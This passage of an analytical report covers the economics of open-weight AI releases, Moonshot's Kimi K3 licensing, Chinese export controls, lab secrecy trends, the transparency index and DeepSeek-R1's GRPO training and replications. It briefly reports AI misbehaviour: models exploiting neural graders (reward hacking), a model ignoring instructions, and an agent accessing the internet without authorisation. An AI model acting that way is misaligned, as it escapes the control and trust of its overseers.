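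Their formulas give these results for one set of values from the paper, with possible fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5:

| Strength of learning, k | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.19 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Incumbent |

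Openness falls by almost four-fifths when the incumbent decides to keep the deployer, and regains most of that loss only when learning is strong enough to justify a lower fee. A policy that requires full openness can therefore backfire. An incumbent that was charging a low fee to keep the deployer could no longer keep it, so it would raise the fee, and the deployer might adapt the model less. This problem can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other models.

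Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models differ little in capability, so their results apply best at or near parity. A closed lab that meets an open-weight equal might become more open or less, depending on how easily its customers can switch models. Switching is expensive for a company that has built its tests and tools around one model, but easy for one that sends the same requests to several. Xu and colleagues warn that a developer's strategy can't be inferred from observed prices and usage, because marketing or differences in capability can produce the same pattern.

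The economic model leaves out copying between labs. The incumbent's openness makes the entrant's AI model easier to use, but not better or cheaper to develop, so the analysis can't show how publishing shortens a technical lead. It also assumes that the incumbent controls the price of access to its AI model. A developer that releases weights under the MIT licence has much less control over that price, because other companies can host the model and charge less. Moonshot keeps some of that control through its licence for K3.

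### Why strong models tend to stay closed

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine how openness depends on the strength of the model. A developer has a general-purpose model with performance α₀ and chooses an openness ω between 0 and 1. A specialist then improves the model to performance α₁ for a particular use, which costs less the more open the model is. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

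[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − hα₁(1 − ω),

where ε measures the reputation it gains from openness, δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, and h is the cost of hosting. By opening the model, the developer exchanges revenue for reputation and passes the hosting costs on to users. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting a model and releasing it safely.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.5 and h is 0.1. If the model is weak, with α₀ at 0.1, the developer gets 0.175 from full openness and 0.04 from keeping the model closed. If it is strong, with α₀ at 1, the developer loses 0.275 from full openness and gets 0.4 from keeping it closed. This example simplifies the paper, in which the two companies bargain over δ and the developer can also choose partial openness. Qiu and colleagues find the same tendency in the full version, where developers partly open weak models so that specialists will improve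 them, and close strong ones because customers will pay for them as they are. Google, for example, releases less capable open models alongside its best closed ones.

Much of the result comes from the assumption that the cost of release rises in proportion to performance. Without that cost, full openness would beat keeping the model closed at every level of performance in the example. A more capable model probably needs more safety work before release, but it isn't obvious that the cost rises so steeply.

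A simple reading of Qiu and colleagues' model does not easily explain why Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed AI models on some tests. But the developer in their model has no competitors, and they leave competition with a closed incumbent to future work. In a real market, a developer's revenue depends on how its AI model compares with others. A follower whose AI model is strong but slightly worse than the leader's may be able to charge for only a small part of its value, which would make δ small and strengthen the case for publishing.

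### Why Moonshot publishes its weights

Three days after Moonshot began selling access to K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that within 48 hours demand had nearly reached the limits of its computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Moonshot also split its subscription into separate plans for general use and programming to spread the load more evenly, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

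A company in this position loses little when other hosts take customers that it can't serve. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that releasing the weights lets Moonshot benefit from computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. American export controls make this more attractive, because they have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls such motives "strategic market openness", where a developer leaves part of the work to companies further down the supply chain in order to compete.

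The rush of customers in July can't have caused Moonshot to release K3's weights. The Indian Express notes that Moonshot had promised them when it launched the model, and it had published K2's weights a year earlier. But Moonshot must have known before the launch that it had too few chips to serve a popular model worldwide, and that could have influenced the decision.

When other companies host a lab's model, they also collect the revenue. Moonshot limits this by selling access for a short time before publishing the weights, 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. Since K3, its licences have also required hosting companies above the $20 million revenue threshold to make a deal with it. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and the investor Kevin Xu expect these deals to give Moonshot a share of the revenue.

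Moonshot AI's K3 licence has looser terms for companies that don't sell general access to the model. They can build it into particular features of their own products without a separate agreement. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3", unless the company gets the model from Moonshot or a certified partner. This exemption gives large customers a reason to choose hosts that pay Moonshot.

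The 12-day paid period itself can't be worth much. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August and that the company was aiming for $2 billion by year-end. Even at that target, Moonshot would take in less than $70 million in 12 days, and only part of that would depend on being the sole supplier. Keeping the weights private for longer might have brought in more customers, but in July Moonshot couldn't serve the ones it already had.

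Extra users aren't necessarily profitable either. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* says fees in China are so low that AI companies lose more money as they gain users. Wei Shen, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in the article, considers an open model a good way to distribute a product but not a complete business model.

The licence creates a legal risk for Moonshot. When American companies could host a Chinese model without a contract, it was unclear whether their government could stop them. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Webster and Kevin Xu, thinks downloading a model might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a revenue-sharing agreement is plainly a business transaction, which the government could block by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

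Moonshot probably started publishing weights to build its reputation. According to Webster and Kevin Xu, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot before developers began using those models, and K3 put it on the front page of the *New York Times*. The later models were also much more capable, so openness wasn't the only reason they drew attention. Moonshot's stricter terms for K3 suggest that once it was well known, it became less willing to give up revenue for publicity.

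Competition among the followers also encourages them to publish, because a follower that kept its weights private would have to persuade customers to pay for something that a similar company was giving away. On 19 July, three days after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that its coming Qwen3.8 model would be open-weight. It had previously tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its own cloud business. The timing suggests a response to K3, though Alibaba may have made the decision earlier. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, fell heavily over the two trading days after the launch, apparently because investors thought K3 would take business from the two companies.

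Recruitment is a weaker explanation for releasing the weights. Bostrom's argument applies well to K3's technical report, which shows other employers what the researchers can do, but Moonshot could have published that report and kept the weights private.

Many foreign customers don't want to send their data to a Chinese company, which explains why Moonshot would publish its weights. When K2 came out in 2025, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* warned companies to be careful about giving data to China. Customers can avoid the problem by running the model themselves or using an American host. Inc. Russia reports that the food delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some simple tasks. It also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, according to Coinbase's chief executive.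 The Coinbase example mostly shows that low prices attract customers. Customers may still have doubts about open models because they can't see the training data.

Distrust of Chinese hosting and the shortage of chips both give Moonshot a reason to release its weights, but if the United States relaxed its chip controls, only the second reason would weaken. Moonshot could serve more customers itself and would have less need of other hosts. It would still need to release the weights to reach customers who refuse to use Chinese servers.

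### Chinese government policy

Chinese leaders have encouraged openness. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai. This encouragement may have made it easier for Moonshot to publish, but the failure of its first closed model had already given it a commercial reason to do so. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) also describes openness mainly as a competitive strategy, which gained Chinese companies trust and users around the world but cost them revenue.

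The government's position became less clear on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a Chinese or international leaderboard. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence. Under the leaderboard rule, a Chinese developer could export a mediocre model freely but would need a licence once its model had nearly caught up with the leaders.

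China's proposed AI export controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Selling access to a model would therefore remain easier than exporting its weights, giving a Chinese lab that was unsure whether to publish one more reason to stay closed. But the government has also proposed automatic licences for open-source exports, and *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already in the public domain.

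Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that took effect immediately and applies until the final rules are in force. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the licensing of model weights for use abroad as an example. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week after the requirement began and published the weights on 4 November, as promised, so the interim rules didn't stop the release. It was unclear at the launch whether the rules covered it, and on 20 November Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the registration requirement as unsettled.

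The final rules could matter more to Moonshot than to a company with data centres abroad. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, and the government has suggested automatic licences for Chinese companies that use their own infrastructure. Moonshot depends on other companies' hardware, and it isn't clear whether its agreements with foreign hosts would qualify for similar treatment. If it had to wait three months for a licence, foreign customers could use the model only through Moonshot's own service for those three months, rather than for 12 days.

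## Which labs became more secretive, and which less?

By the simple calculation above, a lab whose competitors become faster should publish more about its training methods and hide its models' reasoning traces. Leading labs have only partly behaved this way since R1. Google and Anthropic started hiding some of the reasoning they had been showing, but OpenAI started showing more. None of the three has become noticeably more open about how it trains its best models. OpenAI and Amazon have released weights, while Meta and Alibaba have each moved both toward and away from openness.

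Competition from an open-weight model is only one possible reason a lab may become more or less secretive. Labs also consider cost, safety, lawsuits and copying, and some had settled on a policy well before anyone matched their models.

### Reasoning traces

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw trace. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for misbehaviour. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the traces.

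On 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1 came out, OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. R1 very likely caused this change, because DeepSeek was showing users more of its model's reasoning than OpenAI was. Pastor's *Faced With the Rise of DeepSeek* also attributes the decision to R1.

TechTalks' reviewer explains why customers wanted to see a model's reasoning. In earlier tests, o1 was slightly better than R1 at processing messy web data, but R1 was more useful in practice because its trace helped to show where an answer had gone wrong. In one failed experiment, the trace showed that the fault was in the software that retrieved the data, not in the model. When the reviewer later asked o3-mini to value a share portfolio from a messy price file, the new summary of its reasoning was detailed enough for the reviewer to follow each step.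 OpenAI could therefore give customers most of what they wanted without showing competitors the raw text, although a detailed summary may still be useful for distillation.

Google and Anthropic became more secretive in May 2025. Early that year, developers could read the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini models and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. In May, Google replaced the raw text with summaries, and Anthropic released Claude 4 and began summarising the longest traces, which it said were about 5% of all traces.

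R1 gave both companies a reason to hide their raw traces, since DeepSeek had shown how much smaller models could learn from a strong model's traces. But Anthropic chose to show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces a month after R1 came out, when it already knew about R1. It also had a safety reason for hiding them, having warned in February that malicious users might study visible reasoning to find ways around Claude's safeguards. The only evidence linking the change to parity is its timing, which fits only loosely.

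### OpenAI's open-weight models

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. According to Pastor, Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the policy wasn't the highest priority. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said that OpenAI was considering opening models that were no longer state of the art.

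Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, cited demand from startups and developers who wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own hardware and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI postponed the release in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August.

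OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and probably gave up little revenue. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, gpt-oss-120b answered only 16.8% correctly, compared with about 50% for the later GPT-5.1, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI kept o3 closed, along with GPT-5, which came out the same month as gpt-oss. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, developers also open weaker models and sell access to stronger ones.

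Lightcap didn't mention DeepSeek in his explanation. At the launch, Altman told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI also wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and to enable new kinds of research. But companies had wanted to fine-tune models and keep their data in-house for years, and OpenAI had left that market to Meta's Llama models and others, so customer demand alone doesn't explain why OpenAI changed course in early 2025. R1 may have increased that demand by giving customers a strong reasoning model they could run themselves, and Altman's earlier remark shows that OpenAI's leaders were discussing their policy while DeepSeek was in the news. The parity between open and closed models probably contributed to the decision, although OpenAI never gave it as the reason.

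There is little sign that the change went much further. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models fine-tuned to classify content. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra among its releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026, and describes none of them as open-weight. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 two months before this period, and it published those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. OpenAI did not open its main models in those weeks, even though Moonshot's models nearly matched them.

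### Meta, Alibaba and newer open-weight developers

Meta began sharing less information about its models before it stopped publishing the weights of its best ones. It released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report like the one for Llama 2 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). In April 2026, it released Muse Spark as a closed model, but in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

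Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hinted at a more closed policy in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Competition may also have mattered. Llama was the most prominent family of open-weight models before R1, but by late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken it. Giving away models would do less for Meta's reputation once other companies were giving away better ones.

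Meta released Muse Glimmer a few weeks after Moonshot published the K3 weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a major American lab that returned to open weights that summer, probably meaning Meta. Meta can hardly have trained the model in that time, so K3 could only have influenced the decision to publish it, and only the timing suggests that it did.

By late 2025, Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen models in many sizes but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. In July 2026, it promised to open Qwen3.8. If K3 prompted that promise, Alibaba was probably worried that a Chinese competitor was about to give away a better model. How K3 compared with the best American models would have mattered less.

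The French company Mistral moved away from open weights and then back. Its early Mistral 7B was open-weight. It began selling some closed models in early 2024, before R1 was released, so R1 can't be the reason it started. Its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, was also closed, but it has since released Mistral Large 4 with open weights.

Amazon's 2025 flagship, Nova Premier, was also closed, so the release of Ergo's weights in December 2026 is a clearer change. But Amazon rents out the computers on which many customers run open-weight models, so it can profit from a free model more easily than most labs. It would have had this reason to release weights even if no open-weight model had come close to the frontier. Thinking Machines, the American startup that released the open-weight model Inkling, launched a few weeks after R1, so it has no earlier policy to compare.

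These releases haven't made open weights the norm among the strongest models. Companies most often released notable models in 2025 through an API, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a Stanford report. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla.

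### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A yearly index scores companies on what they disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions and gave one point for each satisfactory disclosure. The questions cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build each company's flagship model (34 questions), the model itself and its release (30), and how people use it (36).

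Seven companies wrote reports answering the questions. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. These are the scores of the companies most relevant to open-weight competition:

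| Company | Flagship in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | not scored | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | not scored | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | not scored | 55 | 18 |

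(Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta. The ones in the table are those that agree with their overall average.)

Scores fell partly because the test got harder. Only nine questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers adapted 36 others from earlier questions, added 55 new ones, and stopped giving points for some vague answers. They also had less help from companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they reveal information that outsiders couldn't find. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of the drop in their scores.

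OpenAI and Meta seem to have become more secretive, though how much more is uncertain. OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, compared with six for Google and two for Amazon. All four companies wrote their own reports in both years, so missing reports can't explain the falls. IBM gained 31 points on the new questions, so a company willing to disclose more could still improve its score.

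The researchers' direct comparisons show that OpenAI and Meta became more secretive in some areas. In 2024, OpenAI told the researchers that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. Meta had said that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it disclosed the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. OpenAI also gave much less detail about how it enforced its usage rules for o3 than for GPT-4.

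Parity was probably not the main cause. The 2024 edition came out that May, before o1, so the comparison covers many changes besides R1's release. Google and Anthropic lost less than half as much as OpenAI, but all three should have lost similar amounts if competition from open-weight models had made the leading closed labs more secretive. The largest losses were at Meta and Mistral, neither of which had the best model. Wan and colleagues link the losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, which was well under way before R1.

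The index also shows that companies can publish weights and disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below OpenAI. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 without releasing the weights of its flagship model.

The index is less useful for tracking the disclosure of reasoning traces. It gave Anthropic all four points for disclosures about model behaviour, including one for making intermediate tokens available to users, even though Claude 4 summarises its longest traces.

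### Research methods and training data

Companies that publish weights have rarely published everything needed to repeat the training. Only IBM, of the 13 companies, released code that would let outsiders train and run its model. About half described the stages of training and the aim of each. That was fewer than in earlier editions, and Meta was among the companies that stopped doing so.

OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and techniques "informed by" o3 and other advanced internal models. Competitors can learn from this which models the techniques came from, but little about how they work. OpenAI may believe that competitors have not yet rediscovered what it has learned since o1. If so, R1 doesn't make those later methods less valuable as secrets.

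Google began restricting publication of its AI research before R1's release. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had told its AI researchers to publish their work only after the company had turned it into products. That change followed the success of ChatGPT. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder and was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. This report appeared ten weeks after R1, but it describes an extension of the policy Google had adopted two years earlier. Pressure from competitors probably made Google more secretive, but much of that pressure came from OpenAI, a closed lab.

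Secrecy about training data has more to do with legal risk. Wan and colleagues point to lawsuits by copyright holders, which give developers a reason not to say what they trained on. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. OpenAI describes o3's data as a mix of public information, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave that description a zero for data acquisition.

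A legal duty to disclose hasn't had much effect either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so by March 2026. The rule was in force by then, but fines were not due to begin until August. Four of the five summaries reviewed from other developers met the law's standard, including those from Hugging Face and a Swiss public project, so even small teams can do the work. The paper attributes the large labs' secrecy to competition and fear of liability.

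Open-weight developers keep their training data secret too. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Copyright claims are a better explanation for this secrecy than parity, because they threaten open and closed developers alike. If parity were the main reason, developers that had already given away their weights should have had less to protect.

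### Model size and training compute

OpenAI stopped disclosing the size of its best models almost two years before R1, so R1 can't have caused that decision. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the number of parameters and the amount of computing power used in training, citing competition and safety. It continued to withhold these details for its closed models after R1's release.

The 2025 index shows a sharp difference between open-weight and closed developers in what they disclose about their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta each earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, while OpenAI and Google earned none. On the nine questions about computing power, DeepSeek earned four points, Google one, and OpenAI and Anthropic none. Much of this difference follows from publishing weights, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

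OpenAI also became more open about size and compute, but only for models that it was giving away. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* gives gpt-oss-120b's size as 117 billion parameters and describes its mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI stated that training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It has published no such figures for o3.

Google told the index's researchers that it withheld exact figures for training compute and parameters because, combined with information on architecture and data, they could help competitors reconstruct its approach and might also create security risks. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the standard explanation that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage. Both answers confirm that labs fear being copied, but neither lab mentioned open-weight models, and the same fear would apply to a closed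 competitor.

Parity could eventually weaken Google's argument. If a competitor can match a model without knowing its size, keeping the size secret protects less of a lead. But a lab gains very little by disclosing the size, so it may not do so even when secrecy has almost no benefit. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed far more about computing power than companies with large consumer products. They suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. A change in customers' demands might therefore do more than parity has to make labs open.

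### Models that labs haven't released

Labs have become more willing to discuss some models before releasing them, or without releasing them. OpenAI announced its open-weight model more than four months before publishing it, and told the public when it postponed the release. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had abandoned plans for GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Mythos Preview six weeks after its employees began using it.

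Safety and public scrutiny explain OpenAI's announcement of the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra better than competition from Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro had not yet come out. OpenAI drew attention to a serious fault in the model and had just disclosed several safety failures, including an agent that had accessed the internet without authorisation. Parity might still give labs a reason to announce unreleased models. When an open-weight model matches the best closed one on sale, the closed lab can reassure customers and investors by revealing that it has something better.

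Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published some kind of plan for future models, but outsiders can't tell from a plan which finished models a company is already using internally. They learn about those only when the lab announces them or someone leaks them. Labs that announce more models aren't necessarily hiding fewer, because they may also be building more.

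## How fast did researchers reproduce and extend DeepSeek-R1?

A university group reproduced a small version of DeepSeek's method five days after R1 came out. Another group needed eight weeks to match DeepSeek's result with a larger model. Researchers were still arguing in late 2026 about why the method works. These dates don't show how much time the release saved, because the main ideas were already public in 2024 and several other labs were training similar models.

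### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries to solve a problem and a program checks the answer. On a mathematics problem, the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, so the program can find it and compare it with the known solution. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual rule, a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to grade the reasoning or write examples for the model to copy.

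The method works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct. A later edition of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 training problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify. For reasoning tasks, it also avoided neural-network graders because a model can learn to exploit them.

DeepSeek turned the rewards into changes to the model's weights with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published in 2024. Each round has five steps:

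1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it is than the others.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the above-average answers and less likely to write the others.

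Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. A correct answer counts for more when it is rarer, so a single correct answer in a group of 16 would have an advantage of 3.87. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

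The fifth step has a limit, because a large change based on a few answers could damage the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a piece of text divided by its old probability, and let A be the advantage. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, training stops pushing a token up once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token that had a 1% chance can therefore rise to about 1.2% in one round. A token that had a 90% chance has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. DeepSeek also subtracted a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

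GRPO is based on an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but takes less compute. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse at its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made training easier, but a lab that didn't know about it could have got similar results by tuning PPO carefully.

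### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples. It prompted the model only to reason and then answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September. The January version gave the final score as 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers raised the score to 86.7%.

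R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. But its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages. The table gives the score after each stage on AIME 2024 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges the quality of responses to general requests.

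| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Trained the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Retrained the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 62.1% |
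| R1 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The later training stages made R1 much more pleasant to use but added only two points on AIME. They helped more in programming contests, raising the model's rating from 1,444 to 2,029. Researchers interested in mathematical reasoning could get most of the benefit from R1-Zero's far simpler recipe, which is probably why most replications copied R1-Zero instead of R1.

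DeepSeek partly designed R1's conversational style of reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural first-person style, and DeepSeek used the results as a pattern for generating more examples. In the later edition of the paper, DeepSeek warns readers not to take the style as a sign of human-like intelligence. Researchers who study R1's traces are therefore studying the effects of this editing as well as those of reinforcement learning.

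DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000. That covers 101,000 hours of H800 chip time for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model and different chips. A lab that already had a comparable base model and knew the method could easily have afforded the final runs, but the published figure is a much poorer guide to the cost of developing the method.

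### The first replications

On 25 January 2025, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small reproduction of R1-Zero. According to Mercer and colleagues, the group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba, on about 8,000 school and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model's score on AIME rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its score on MATH from 52.4% to 77.2%. Its answers became longer and began to include self-correction, as R1-Zero's had. The group used PPO instead of GRPO, which is further evidence that the choice of algorithm wasn't essential.

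AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the group's improvement there amounts to five more problems. Five days is a short time to set up, run and write up such an experiment, so the group probably had much of the software ready and may have been doing similar work before R1 came out.

TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared at about the same time. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The developers put the cost at under $30. TinyZero showed that students could watch a model learn to search for and check solutions, but success at one kind of arithmetic puzzle is much narrower than R1's general abilities.

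Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed to rebuild DeepSeek's missing code and data in three steps. It would first collect reasoning traces from R1 and train smaller models on them, then reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally repeat the whole sequence of training stages. Hugging Face announced on 26 May, four months after R1's release, that it had completed the first step. That step used data generated by R1, so it reproduced DeepSeek's smaller models but not the training that produced R1.

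Two papers in March 2025 improved GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train R1. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed *DAPO* (2025) with Tsinghua University and released it with its training code and data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) corrects a bias in GRPO, producing a version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

| Work | Days after R1 | Base model | Training data | Compute | Result |
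|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 4 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Countdown puzzles | Under $30 | Learned to search and check answers |
| Hong Kong replication | 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 MATH problems | – | AIME: 16.7% to 33.3% |
| *DAPO* | 56 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 mathematics problems | Half the training steps of DeepSeek's 32B run | AIME 2024: near 0% to 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | 40 to 70 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Harder MATH problems (levels 3 to 5) | 27 hours on 8 A100 chips | Best result of its kind, by its developers' account |
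| Open-R1, first step | 126 | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 350,000 traces from R1 | – | Similar to DeepSeek's own 7B distilled model |

Dr. GRPO's run took 216 chip-hours, less than a four-hundredth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, although the chips were different. University departments can run experiments this small, which helps explain why so many appeared so quickly. However, none of the projects in the table trained a model close to R1's size, and the best of them scored far below R1-Zero on AIME.

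### What the replicators had to work out

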